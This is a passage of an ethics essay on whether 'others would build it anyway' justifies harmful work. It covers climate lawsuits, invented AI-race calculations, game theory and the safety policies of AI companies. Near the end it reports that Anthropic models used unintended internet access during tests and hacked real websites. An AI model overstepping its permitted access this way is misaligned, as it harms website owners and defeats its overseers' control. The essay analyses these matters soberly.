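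Under Dutch law, a claimant must have a sufficient interest in what it asks for. The judges tested this by comparing the situation with and without the order. This is the same comparison as in the counterfactual account of harm, but the judges used it to test whether the order would do any good.

Shell's economic expert, Richard Druce, relied on the 2001 collapse of Enron, a large oil and gas trader. The collapse affected the market for immediate delivery of oil for only a few months, which suggested that other traders had quickly taken over Enron's business. Milieudefensie replied that Enron was mainly a middleman, whereas Shell has its own tankers, refineries and storage and lends to independent producers. Erickson and Green argued that a restriction at any stage of producing and selling oil could raise the price to consumers, and cited the American estimates.

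The court found this reply unconvincing. Shell could sell less fuel while still offering transport and finance to whoever sold it instead. The American research covered limits on a whole country's production, not on one company's sales, and other companies can make up for lost sales more easily than for lost production. The court concluded that nobody had established that a smaller resale business would reduce emissions.

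The difference between production and sales is a good reason to doubt the order, because a trader who stops reselling oil doesn't remove any from the market, and others can take over at almost the same price. If *s* is 50 and *d* is 0.5, consumption falls by only about 1 per cent of the sales withdrawn. The difference in size is a weaker reason. A small producer affects the price less than a whole country does, but if they sell in the same market, then under the formula consumption falls by the same fraction of each barrel they leave in the ground.

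The court might therefore have ruled differently on production. It thought it plausible that meeting the world's climate goals will require limits on the supply of fossil fuels as well as on demand. Once a company has paid for wells and pipelines, it can sell fuel cheaply and has a strong incentive to keep using them for as long as possible, which makes it harder for cleaner energy to compete. The court said Shell's planned investments in new fields might conflict with the company's duty of care, but it did not have to decide this.

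### Appeals and newer rulings

The claimants appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard the case in May 2026. According to Welingelichte Kringen's news report *Milieudefensie hoopt dat Hoge Raad Shell dwingt tot CO2-reductie*, the Supreme Court mainly considers whether the lower court applied the law correctly. An advocate-general will give the judges an independent advisory opinion before they rule, probably in the first half of 2027.

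In July, Milieudefensie accused Shell of contradicting itself. According to Duurzaam Ondernemen's *'Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak'*, which gives Milieudefensie's side, Shell had argued that an order forcing it to cut emissions would seriously endanger energy supplies, but also that other companies would bring the same oil and gas to market. If other companies replaced all of Shell's supply, customers would lose no energy. Both arguments can be partly right if they replaced only some of it, but Shell would then have to admit that the order would reduce emissions.

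In 2017, an American court ruled that a federal mining agency had been illogical in counting the economic benefits of expanding a Montana coal mine while assuming that the expansion would not add to emissions because people would burn other coal instead. A developer who cites a rival can make the same mistake. If the rival would sell an equally dangerous drone, its buyers would also get most of the benefits that the director claims for hers.

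Milieudefensie has begun a second case to make Shell stop developing new oil and gas fields, as Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Tweede Klimaatzaak tegen Shell over nieuwe olie- en gasvelden officieel van start* reported in April 2026. Shell can't answer that other traders would sell the same barrels, because those barrels would stay underground. It would have to argue that other producers would extract more, and the available estimates suggest that they would replace only part of the lost supply.

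Environmental groups sued the oil company TotalEnergies under a French law that requires large companies to publish a plan for preventing serious harm to people and the environment. In June 2026, a French court gave the company six months to add its customers' emissions to the plan, along with measures to address them, as Boursorama's *TotalEnergies sommé par la justice de prendre en compte ses émissions indirectes* reports. The court held that producing oil and gas is inherently linked to burning them, but it refused to order the production cuts the groups wanted because the law didn't allow judges to make such decisions for the company. TotalEnergies announced in July that it would appeal, according to La Tribune's *Devoir de vigilance* (2026).

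The inherent link shows that the company's oil leads to emissions, but not that total emissions would be lower if the company produced less. According to Milieudefensie, the French court also rejected TotalEnergies' argument that an obligation to act on these emissions would be ineffective.

### Who has to prove replacement

The Australian and Dutch courts both found that one side hadn't given enough evidence about replacement, but opposite sides lost as a result.

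| | Rocky Hill | Shell |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted something from the court | The mining company, which wanted permission | The claimants, who wanted an order against Shell |
| What others would have to replace | Coal from a new mine | Mainly the resale of fuel that others produce |
| What the evidence failed to show | That new mines abroad would replace the coal | That fewer sales would mean lower emissions |
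| Who lost the point | The mining company | The claimants |

The simplest explanation is that each court expected the party that wanted something to prove its case, but this doesn't fit an earlier case Preston mentions, which the Urgenda Foundation brought against the Dutch state. The state was the defendant, yet it had to prove its claim that companies would move abroad if the Netherlands cut emissions faster. The Hague Court of Appeal rejected the claim because the state hadn't substantiated it. Perhaps the difference is that cutting a country's emissions normally reduces global emissions, so the state needed evidence for an exception, whereas reselling less oil doesn't normally reduce how much people burn.

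The two courts also disagreed about the value of setting an example. Preston thought developing countries might follow Australia if it refused new mines. The Dutch judges found it too speculative to assume that an order against Shell would make other investors more cautious.

Neither court tried to estimate what share of the supply others would replace. If the American estimates applied to Rocky Hill, refusing the mine would prevent between 20% and 60% of its customers' 36 million tonnes of emissions, or 7.2 million to 21.6 million tonnes. A judge's figure could range from zero, if the judge assumed full replacement, to all 36 million tonnes, if the judge ignored replacement.

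Outside a courtroom, the director of the drone company should have to prove the replacement claim if she uses it to justify endangering bystanders. Like the mining company, she wants to do something dangerous that other people would otherwise have good reason to stop. She probably also knows more about her rival than the bystanders do. But someone who wants a government to close her company should have some evidence that closing it would make people safer. That might be hard to show if the company only resold drones that another firm would make anyway.

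### Why a new technology is different

The formula works best for a small producer in a large market. If Rocky Hill never opens, dozens of mines may each sell slightly more coal. But a new weapon may have only two or three possible makers, so there may be no gradual response to a higher price. Either another firm builds it or nobody does, and the effect of holding back depends on how likely that firm is to succeed and how long it would take.

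Suppose the director's drone would kill 10 bystanders a year for ten years. If she abandons it, there is an 80 per cent chance that her rival will start selling an equally deadly drone two years later, and a 20 per cent chance that nobody will build one during the ten years. Then

expected lives saved by abandoning it = 0.8 × (2 × 10) + 0.2 × (10 × 10) = 36.

If her company abandoned the drone, 64 of the 100 deaths would still be expected. Nearly half of the 36 lives saved would come from delay alone. The two-year delay might also give governments time to agree on rules or engineers time to invent a defence. If a defence made the drone harmless from the third year, all the deaths would occur in the first two years, and abandoning the drone would prevent them all even if the rival was certain to build its own.

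Delay can matter for coal as well. Tim Buckley, the financial analyst who gave evidence against the Rocky Hill mine, thought new ways of making steel might remove the need for coking coal during the mine's lifetime. One Swedish project aimed to use hydrogen instead. But coal mining is an old industry, and delaying one mine doesn't give people much more time to learn how to deal with the others.

The first success with a new technology can also create the competitors that its maker later cites as a justification. People in Indonesia already know that coal can be used as fuel, with or without the Rocky Hill mine. But building a working drone proves that the design is possible, shows rivals which approach to copy and may train engineers who later work for them. Matthew Meselson made a similar argument against the American biological weapons programme.

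This changes the comparison, because the rival's chance of success now depends on what the director does. Suppose the rival has a 30 per cent chance of building a drone by itself but an 80 per cent chance if it can copy hers. When she is deciding whether to build her drone, the relevant figure is 30 per cent. After she has launched it, she may observe correctly that the rival is very likely to follow, but her own decision raised that chance.

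## Two developers who each cite the other

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) uses a fictional company, OpenMind, to show how making an AI system safe could involve mistreating it. In 2080, OpenMind builds Emma, a working computer emulation of a human brain, by combining brain scans from thousands of volunteers into a single mind. By the time the company releases Emma, the science strongly suggests that she is conscious.

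OpenMind trains Emma to be safe because an emulation whose goals conflicted with people's could threaten humanity. Its engineers trick her into believing she has escaped into the real world. If they dislike what she then does, they erase her memory and adjust her brain. An automated process makes her anxious or afraid when she has unwelcome thoughts, and the company routinely deletes copies of her. One stage of training lasts just under two years, during which Emma experiences about ten million years. OpenMind then sells her labour, with special editions of her for armies and totalitarian regimes. Bradley and Saad count ten kinds of wrong in this treatment, including destruction, deception, brainwashing and exploitation.

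OpenMind could argue that if it took the time to treat Emma ethically, less ethical companies would finish first and capture the market, and emulations would fare far worse.

### Three replies to OpenMind

People have committed many atrocities against outsiders for the supposed good of their own group, so Bradley and Saad think we should be sceptical by default when someone proposes to harm Emma for the greater good. This reply works best against two other versions of the plea, in which OpenMind mistreats Emma to protect humanity from unsafe emulations or to bring people the benefits of emulation sooner. When OpenMind cites its rivals' cruelty, it claims to be helping other emulations, so it isn't sacrificing an outsider for its own kind. But Bradley and Saad say about a related defence that a thief can't make up for a theft by giving a generous present to a stranger, and OpenMind likewise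 can't repay Emma by giving later emulations better lives.

They also object that the argument is self-fulfilling. A company that mistreats its emulations because it fears its rivals adds to the pressure that those rivals cite, and the pressure would ease if every company ignored the argument and treated its emulations well. The case of a runaway trolley is different, because preparing to divert the trolley doesn't make it more dangerous.

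Finally, they hold that OpenMind has a special burden to avoid contributing to a dangerous race because it is the front-runner. They don't say why, but one plausible reason is that a leader has time to spare. If OpenMind is two years ahead and treating Emma decently would delay it by one, it could do so and still finish first, so the mistreatment would be unnecessary.

Bradley and Saad concede that the plea's being self-fulfilling may not be a decisive objection to it, because the ethics of technological races is so difficult. This seems right, because if OpenMind's rivals really will treat emulations worse, the fact that those rivals use the same argument doesn't help the emulations.

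### A calculation with two developers

The same difficulty arises when the danger is a catastrophe for everyone. Suppose a company called Orion is deciding whether to build a dangerous AI system, and its rival, Lyra, is already building one. All the figures here are invented. If only Lyra builds, the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent. If Orion joins, each has a 50 per cent chance of finishing first, and only the first system matters. Orion's system carries a 10 per cent risk. Lyra now has to hurry, so it skips some tests and its risk rises to 25 per cent. Then

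risk if both build = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 25% = 17.5%.

Orion reduces the risk by 2.5 percentage points by joining. Half the time its safer system replaces Lyra's, which takes off 5 points. The other half of the time Lyra wins with a more dangerous system than it would have built alone, which adds back 2.5. If *h* is Lyra's risk when it hurries, joining helps only if

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × *h* < 20%,

so *h* must be below 30 per cent. If it were 40 per cent, Orion would raise the total to 25 per cent by joining.

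If neither company builds, the risk is 1 per cent, but Orion can't bring this about alone because Lyra has already started. Suppose instead that Orion were the front-runner and that its launch made Lyra more likely to build, as with the drone that a rival could copy. If Lyra had a 30 per cent chance of building without Orion's launch and were certain to build after it, Orion's launch would raise the total risk from 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1% = 6.7% to 17.5%.

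### When the rival has the same figures

Suppose Lyra's managers believe about Orion what Orion's managers believe about Lyra. Lyra's managers think their own system carries a 10 per cent risk, and that Orion's would carry 20 per cent if Orion worked alone and 25 per cent if it hurried. Each company concludes that it should build. Both conclusions follow from their premises, but the companies can't each be more careful than the other, so at least one argument has a false premise.

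| What is true | Orion's risk in the race | Lyra's risk in the race | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion is right about both | 10% | 25% | 17.5% |
| Lyra is right about both | 25% | 10% | 17.5% |
| Each is right only about itself | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Each is right only about the other | 25% | 25% | 25% |

In the last row, both companies joined to make the world safer, and the risk is higher than if either had built alone.

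Each company should also take the other's opinion as a reason to doubt its own. Suppose exactly one of them is careful, and a careful company working alone would carry a risk of 8 per cent. Let *q* be the chance that Orion is the careful one. If Orion joins, the risk is 17.5 per cent either way. If it stays out, the risk is 20 per cent when Lyra is careless and 8 per cent when Lyra is careful. Joining then lowers the expected risk only if

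20% × *q* + 8% × (1 − *q*) > 17.5%,

which means *q* must be above about 0.79. The two companies' chances of being the careful one add up to 1, so they can't both reach 79 per cent on the same evidence. Orion would need evidence that favours it, such as independent test results. Its good opinion of itself wouldn't be enough, because Lyra has one too.

### Doing the best act while the group does badly

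People who know all the facts and want only the best outcome can still end up with a worse one. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, shows how with two agents, Whiff and Poof. Each has a button, and neither can influence what the other does. The numbers measure how good each outcome is.

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

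Suppose neither pushes. If Whiff alone had pushed, the value would have fallen from 6 to 0, so he did the best he could, given what Poof did. The same is true of Poof. Both acted rightly according to act-utilitarianism, which requires each person to choose the available act with the best consequences. Yet they could have produced 10 if both had pushed. Regan calls the theory indeterminate because both agents satisfy it whether they both push or both refrain.

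Orion and Lyra are in a similar position because each believes it is the careful company.

| | Lyra builds | Lyra stops |
|---|---|---|
| Orion builds | 17.5% | 8% |
| Orion stops | 20% | 1% |

Orion should build if Lyra builds and stop if Lyra stops. Lyra thinks it is the careful one, so it concludes that it should also do whatever Orion does. It is mistaken, because if it stopped while Orion kept building, the risk would fall to 8 per cent. Lyra believes the risk would rise to 20 per cent, so both keep building, and the risk is 17.5 times as high as if both had stopped. A race for profit could be worse, because each company might then want to build even if the other stopped.

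Regan argues that even an agreement may not be enough. If Whiff and Poof agree to push and then both break the agreement, each has still done the best he could, given what the other did. The agreement helps only if it makes them more likely to push, and Regan thinks act-utilitarians can't assume it will.

Under his alternative, co-operative utilitarianism, each agent identifies the others who are willing and able to co-operate, then does his part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), a blog post about Regan's book, faults some other theories for telling people to do what would be best if everyone did it, which can go badly when only one person complies. Regan's procedure avoids this mistake. On his theory, Orion would first have to find out whether Lyra was willing to stop too, and wouldn't have to stop just because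 a world without either system would be safer.

Parfit (1984) agreed that consequentialism is indeterminate in such cases, but denied that this makes it self-defeating. People who follow it might produce the best outcome, though the theory doesn't ensure that they will. In a later draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) argued that Regan's complicated theory was unnecessary, because we can just say that each person acts rightly but that "we" act wrongly, since together we could have done better. Parfit pictured two people on the lower of two peaks. Either would go downhill by moving alone, because each can move only in straight lines, like a rook in chess. They can move diagonally, like a queen, and reach the higher peak only if they move together. He added that the pair can't deserve blame if neither person does.

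Parfit thought this was a puzzle for theorists rather than a practical problem. The best outcome stands out, so each person should expect the other to aim for it and should do the same. The invented figures give this some support. If *r* is the chance that Lyra will stop, then

expected risk if Orion stops = 20% − 19% × *r*;

expected risk if Orion builds = 17.5% − 9.5% × *r*.

Orion should stop if *r* is above about 0.26, even if Lyra will probably build.

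But Orion can see that Lyra has already started. Parfit considers a similar case where a credible joker has told each person that the other will choose the worse option. Each should then choose it too, and Parfit blames the joker rather than the theory. The American double agents who fed Moscow stories about secret biological weapons may have had a similar effect. Two developers can mislead each other without a joker, since each takes its rival's preparations as proof that the rival will never stop.

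In *Doing Our Best*, Hayward (2023) objects to treating other people's choices as fixed in this way. What people think they ought to do partly determines what they will do, so moral guidance can't just be about reacting to the world as we find it. If Orion's engineers argued publicly that both companies should stop, they might persuade some of Lyra's engineers.

### A model of the race

Companies also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for *n* teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

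Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But the team has a 1 in *n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so

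chance of disaster = 1 − *μ*/(*en*),

or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. When *e* is 1 and *μ* is 2, the formulas for the model's three information conditions give these chances of disaster.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk is higher with more teams, and lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. When every team knows how capable all the teams are, the leader takes risks if the second team is close behind.

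Both patterns have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can make the race safer because the winner is less likely to be weak. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1.3 per cent with five. If capability and enmity both matter little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. With two teams and both *e* and *μ* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent when they know each other's capabilities and 78 per cent when each knows only its own, though it is lower still, at 50 per cent, when neither knows any capabilities.

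OpenMind's plea is closely related to enmity in this model. A company that thinks a rival's success would be almost as bad as a disaster has a high *e*, so it will cut its own precautions to avoid losing. A sincere belief that the rival is the greater evil can therefore make the company's own system more dangerous. But the model can't show whether that belief is true, because its teams differ only in capability, whereas OpenMind claims to be more ethical than its rivals.

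These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from observations of real companies. Researchers have also run some experiments with human participants, and the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) fits the model's prediction about weak teams. The model is also static, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, so its teams, unlike real companies, can't make an offer and wait for an answer.

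### Whether one company can choose for everyone

A company accused of fuelling a race can reply that it controls only its own behaviour, while the self-fulfilling objection depends on what would happen if every company changed course. Glover rejected the question "What if everyone did that?" for a similar reason. If Lyra will build the technology regardless, the risk is 20 per cent if Orion stops and 17.5 per cent if it continues.

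The reply is correct if Orion can only build or stop. But Orion can also offer to stop if Lyra does. If Lyra accepts and keeps its word, the risk falls to 1 per cent. If Lyra refuses, Orion can still build, though it may have lost time. Suppose the delay reduces Orion's chance of finishing first to 40 per cent, so that the risk after a refusal is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 25% = 19%. If *a* is the chance that Lyra accepts and complies, then

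expected risk after the offer = 1% × *a* + 19% × (1 − *a*).

This is below 17.5 per cent whenever *a* is above about 0.08. Orion should therefore make the offer even if Lyra will almost certainly refuse. The offer is also a practical way to find out who is willing to co-operate, as Regan's theory requires.

This calculation assumes that Orion would find out about a refusal before stopping. If Lyra could pretend to accept and carry on in secret, Orion might stop while Lyra kept building, so each company needs a way to check on the other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that slow down together, where a firm can develop new capabilities internally for some time before its rival detects them. The longer this lag is, the larger the lead the firm can build before the rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement.

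If a third company could build the same system, the offer must include it too, because an agreement between only Orion and Lyra might not bring the risk anywhere near 1 per cent. But Orion gives up nothing by offering to stop once every developer in the world has stopped, because that is so unlikely to happen. Orion would do better to name the few companies close enough to compete and say what evidence it would accept from them.

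If Lyra rejects a serious offer, Orion can fairly say that it tried to end the race and couldn't do so alone. It can then return to its argument for building, if it still has good evidence that it is the more careful company. If Orion never made an offer that required little sacrifice and had a reasonable chance of success, it can't excuse itself by saying that it doesn't choose for Lyra, because whether to make the offer was its own choice.

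OpenMind could make a similar offer to treat its emulations ethically if its rivals did the same. But if they refused, that would strengthen OpenMind's case less than Orion's. Orion can argue that building lowers a risk everyone shares. OpenMind would still be harming Emma for the sake of other emulations, so it would have to meet the high bar that Bradley and Saad set for harming some individuals to benefit others.

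## AI companies that say others would build it anyway

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, uses an argument much like Orion's in its safety policy. In September 2023 it promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated the promise, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) dropped it.

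Anthropic's reason was that the total risk depends on several developers. If one paused to build safeguards while the others carried on without any, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast the industry moved. The one that paused would also lose its ability to do useful safety research, so the world could end up less safe. This is a lesser-evil defence, with an industry led by careless companies as the greater evil. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not arisen yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

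From 2024, a footnote qualified the old promise by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. To use this exception, the company would have had to admit how great the overall risk was and press the American government to act. Version 3.0 made the argument about rivals central to the policy.

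### What the company still promises

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, recommends that any developer of such a system be able to show that even a powerful state couldn't steal it and use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, complete logs of its AI development and better testing, but it doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety.

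Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and helped devise policies of this kind in 2023, defended the change. He had wanted the policies to act as forcing functions, meaning that a company would work urgently on a safeguard because it had said it couldn't safely proceed without one. Anthropic hopes to get the same effect from ambitious but achievable public goals. Karnofsky also wrote in 2023 that the whole world would pause if it were up to him, but that he was less sure about a pause by only some developers.

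A goal that a company may miss puts less pressure on it than a rule that stops its work. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the goals are not hard commitments, though Anthropic says falling short would reflect poorly on it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the document a plan of action that Anthropic can change at any time, so outsiders mainly have to trust the company. He also thinks the change in policy broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. Anyone who took a job at Anthropic because of the old promise has grounds for complaint, even if the new policy is better for the world.

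### Marginal and absolute risk

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months to explain why it thinks it may continue. In version 3.4, it defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems impose relatively little risk, given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) contrasts this with absolute risk, defined as the risk the industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This is close to asking "What if everyone did that?", which Glover thought was the wrong way to decide what one person should do. But Anthropic uses the question to measure a danger, and it stops the company from using its rivals' models to excuse a dangerous model of its own.

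Absolute and marginal risk can differ greatly. Suppose four companies sell models that would each give a terrorist the same help, and that this creates a 10 per cent chance of a terrible attack. If any one company withdrew its model, the terrorist would use another. The absolute risk is 10 per cent, but each company's marginal risk is zero. Each company, like each of the four assassins aiming at Vera, makes no difference on its own, so all four could publish accurate analyses showing that they add no risk.

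Accidents are different. Suppose each company has an independent 3 per cent chance of losing control of an AI system in its own laboratory. Then

risk with four companies = 1 − 0.97⁴ ≈ 11.5%;

risk with three companies = 1 − 0.97³ ≈ 8.7%.

Each company's marginal risk is now about 2.7 percentage points, nearly all of its own 3 per cent risk. An accident at a rival doesn't prevent one at Anthropic, just as a Soviet anthrax leak would not have prevented an American one. Marginal risk analysis is therefore much more useful for defending the sale of a model when customers could easily buy a similar one elsewhere than for defending dangerous work inside the company.

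Read strictly, the word "unavoidably" in the definition also excludes risks that a rival takes partly because Anthropic is ahead, or would not take if Anthropic offered to slow down. Anthropic could not cite those risks in its defence.

Anthropic has to disclose more if it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on a marginal risk analysis to justify going ahead. It must then report four things:

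1. how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors;
2. how the comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
3. what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models or making more capable ones;
4. what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the board, must also approve it. Separately, Anthropic must acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the company adds little to the total risk.

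These rules cover much of what a good lesser-evil defence needs. The first item asks whether a replacement would be worse, and the fourth asks whether there is a less harmful way to stop it. But the rules don't require Anthropic to estimate what its rivals would do if it slowed down, which is the subject of the replacement claim. Comparing today's safeguards can show that a rival is careless without showing that the rival would take Anthropic's place.

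### Whether Anthropic has used the argument

Neither of the Risk Reports that Anthropic published under the new policy by November 2026 seems to have relied on marginal risk. In February the company rated the risk as low or very low in all four categories it examined (sabotage by AI models, automated research and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons). It concluded that continuing passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because this kept it in a position to do good, for example by making safety practices cheap enough for others to copy and by advising governments with the authority of a leading developer. Anthropic added that it might have to rely more on this argument if the risks rose.

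The August *Risk Report* took the same approach. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it discusses both absolute and marginal risk, rates the main dangers as low and again concludes that the company's work passes a cost-benefit test. He sums up its account of the benefits as "You should see the other guy." He grants that some of the claimed benefits are real, but points out that Anthropic can't be objective about whether it should exist.

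So Anthropic has officially argued that its models are safe enough, not that other companies' models would be worse. That case depends on the ratings being right. METR (2026), an independent AI evaluator, reviewed the February report and thought it didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models covered in August was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's warning threshold. If Anthropic underestimates the absolute risk, it can continue without making the marginal argument or getting the extra approval that argument requires.

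### The promise to delay

An appendix to version 3.4 sets out what Anthropic will do in certain competitive situations. Its promises concern "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as met if AI progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as before, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

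| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level has contained the risk | To delay until it matches or exceeds their safety |
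| A competitor at or near this level is careless, or the evidence is unclear | Nothing specific, though it would strongly consider pausing |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first promise reflects the point OpenMind's critics made that front-runners can use their lead for safety. But the size of the lead limits how long the company can delay. Suppose Anthropic is nine months ahead and considers a lead of less than three months insignificant. If its rivals keep going at the same speed, it can delay for six months. If the safeguards take a year to build, the promise stops applying after those six months, and Anthropic may resume without them.

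The third row covers a close race in which at least one company is careless, the situation that worries most people. Anthropic and a rival could each be unsure how far the other had got, so neither would have the clear evidence that a delay requires. General Groves applied a similar standard to the atomic bomb project, which he wouldn't stop until he had proof that there was no German bomb.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026, just before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic told the American financial regulator that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. According to a document dated the day before, its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain about this.

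If a highly capable model is now imminent, the first promise depends on whether Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Its closest competitor, OpenAI, says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, which was about sixteen months away, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The policy doesn't define "soon", and Anthropic decides for itself whether the condition holds.

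### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Unlike Anthropic's promise to delay, which applies when Anthropic is ahead, the promise in OpenAI's 2018 Charter applies when OpenAI is behind. OpenAI said it would stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

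Together, the two promises could end a race between these companies. If Anthropic were clearly ahead and OpenAI judged it careful enough, OpenAI would stop competing. With no rival close behind, Anthropic would then have to delay until it had contained the risk. But OpenAI decides whether Anthropic counts as value-aligned, and a third company could take OpenAI's place. The two companies are still competing.

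The April 2025 version of OpenAI's more detailed policy, the Preparedness Framework, allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge that it is relaxing its requirements, and judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

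The last condition may be easy to meet. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and the careless rival's rate 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be the safer of the two. The condition about overall risk is more demanding, but it tests marginal risk, so companies could relax their safeguards one after another, each passing the test by pointing to the company that did so before it.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is less specific. It recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all relevant developers used them, and warns that whether the company itself adopts them may depend on what others do. This is reasonable for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if thieves could steal an equally dangerous model elsewhere. It is less reasonable for safeguards against a company losing control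 of its own system, because these reduce the risk whether or not anyone else has them.

### Whether a careful company makes the field safer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a more ambitious defence than the marginal argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he founded the company to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company. He calls his method a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is workable and other companies copy it, with competition for staff giving them a reason to. He says he tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

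Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. So his defence, unlike Orion's, doesn't require Anthropic to finish first. But he admits that the leading company gains influence more easily, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A company can therefore make each system safer while also speeding up the arrival of all of them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe would be 20 per cent without Anthropic. Its research and example reduce this by 4 percentage points. But each year by which it brings dangerous AI forward adds 1.5 points, because governments and researchers have less time to prepare. If it brings dangerous AI forward by *y* years,

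change in risk = 1.5 × *y* − 4 percentage points.

At two years, Anthropic reduces the risk by 1 point. At three years, it increases the risk by half a point. The two effects cancel at about 2.7 years. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to know which figure is most accurate.

A leading company can speed up its rivals in several ways. Mowshowitz's account of the August report lists some that Anthropic itself describes. Competitors train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models, use Claude for their own AI development in breach of its terms, and benefit as Anthropic's research spreads. Anthropic's commercial success also attracts investment to the field. Mowshowitz adds that companies push harder when they are behind, and thinks this has had a large effect on OpenAI. Some critics go further and say that no laboratory should be building such systems, because each company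 that moves first creates the race it later cites as a reason to build.

Amodei's argument also depends on Anthropic being more careful than the companies it influences. The August report gives some reason to doubt that it is. During one set of safety tests, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. In another case, about 50,000 people working on human feedback exchanged 133 million messages with its models over almost a year without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons.

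These failures don't show that Anthropic is less careful than its rivals, who may have made similar mistakes without publishing them. Mowshowitz thinks the rate of mistakes is no worse than he would have expected, and gives the company credit for revealing them. But Orion needed evidence strong enough to outweigh its rival's equally high opinion of itself, and a good record of disclosure is only part of that evidence.

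### Joining, consenting and refusing

In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was leaving the funder Open Philanthropy to help shape Claude's character at Anthropic. He thinks anyone trying to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could justify it only by the prospect of other people building it. He nevertheless considers Anthropic's overall effect positive.

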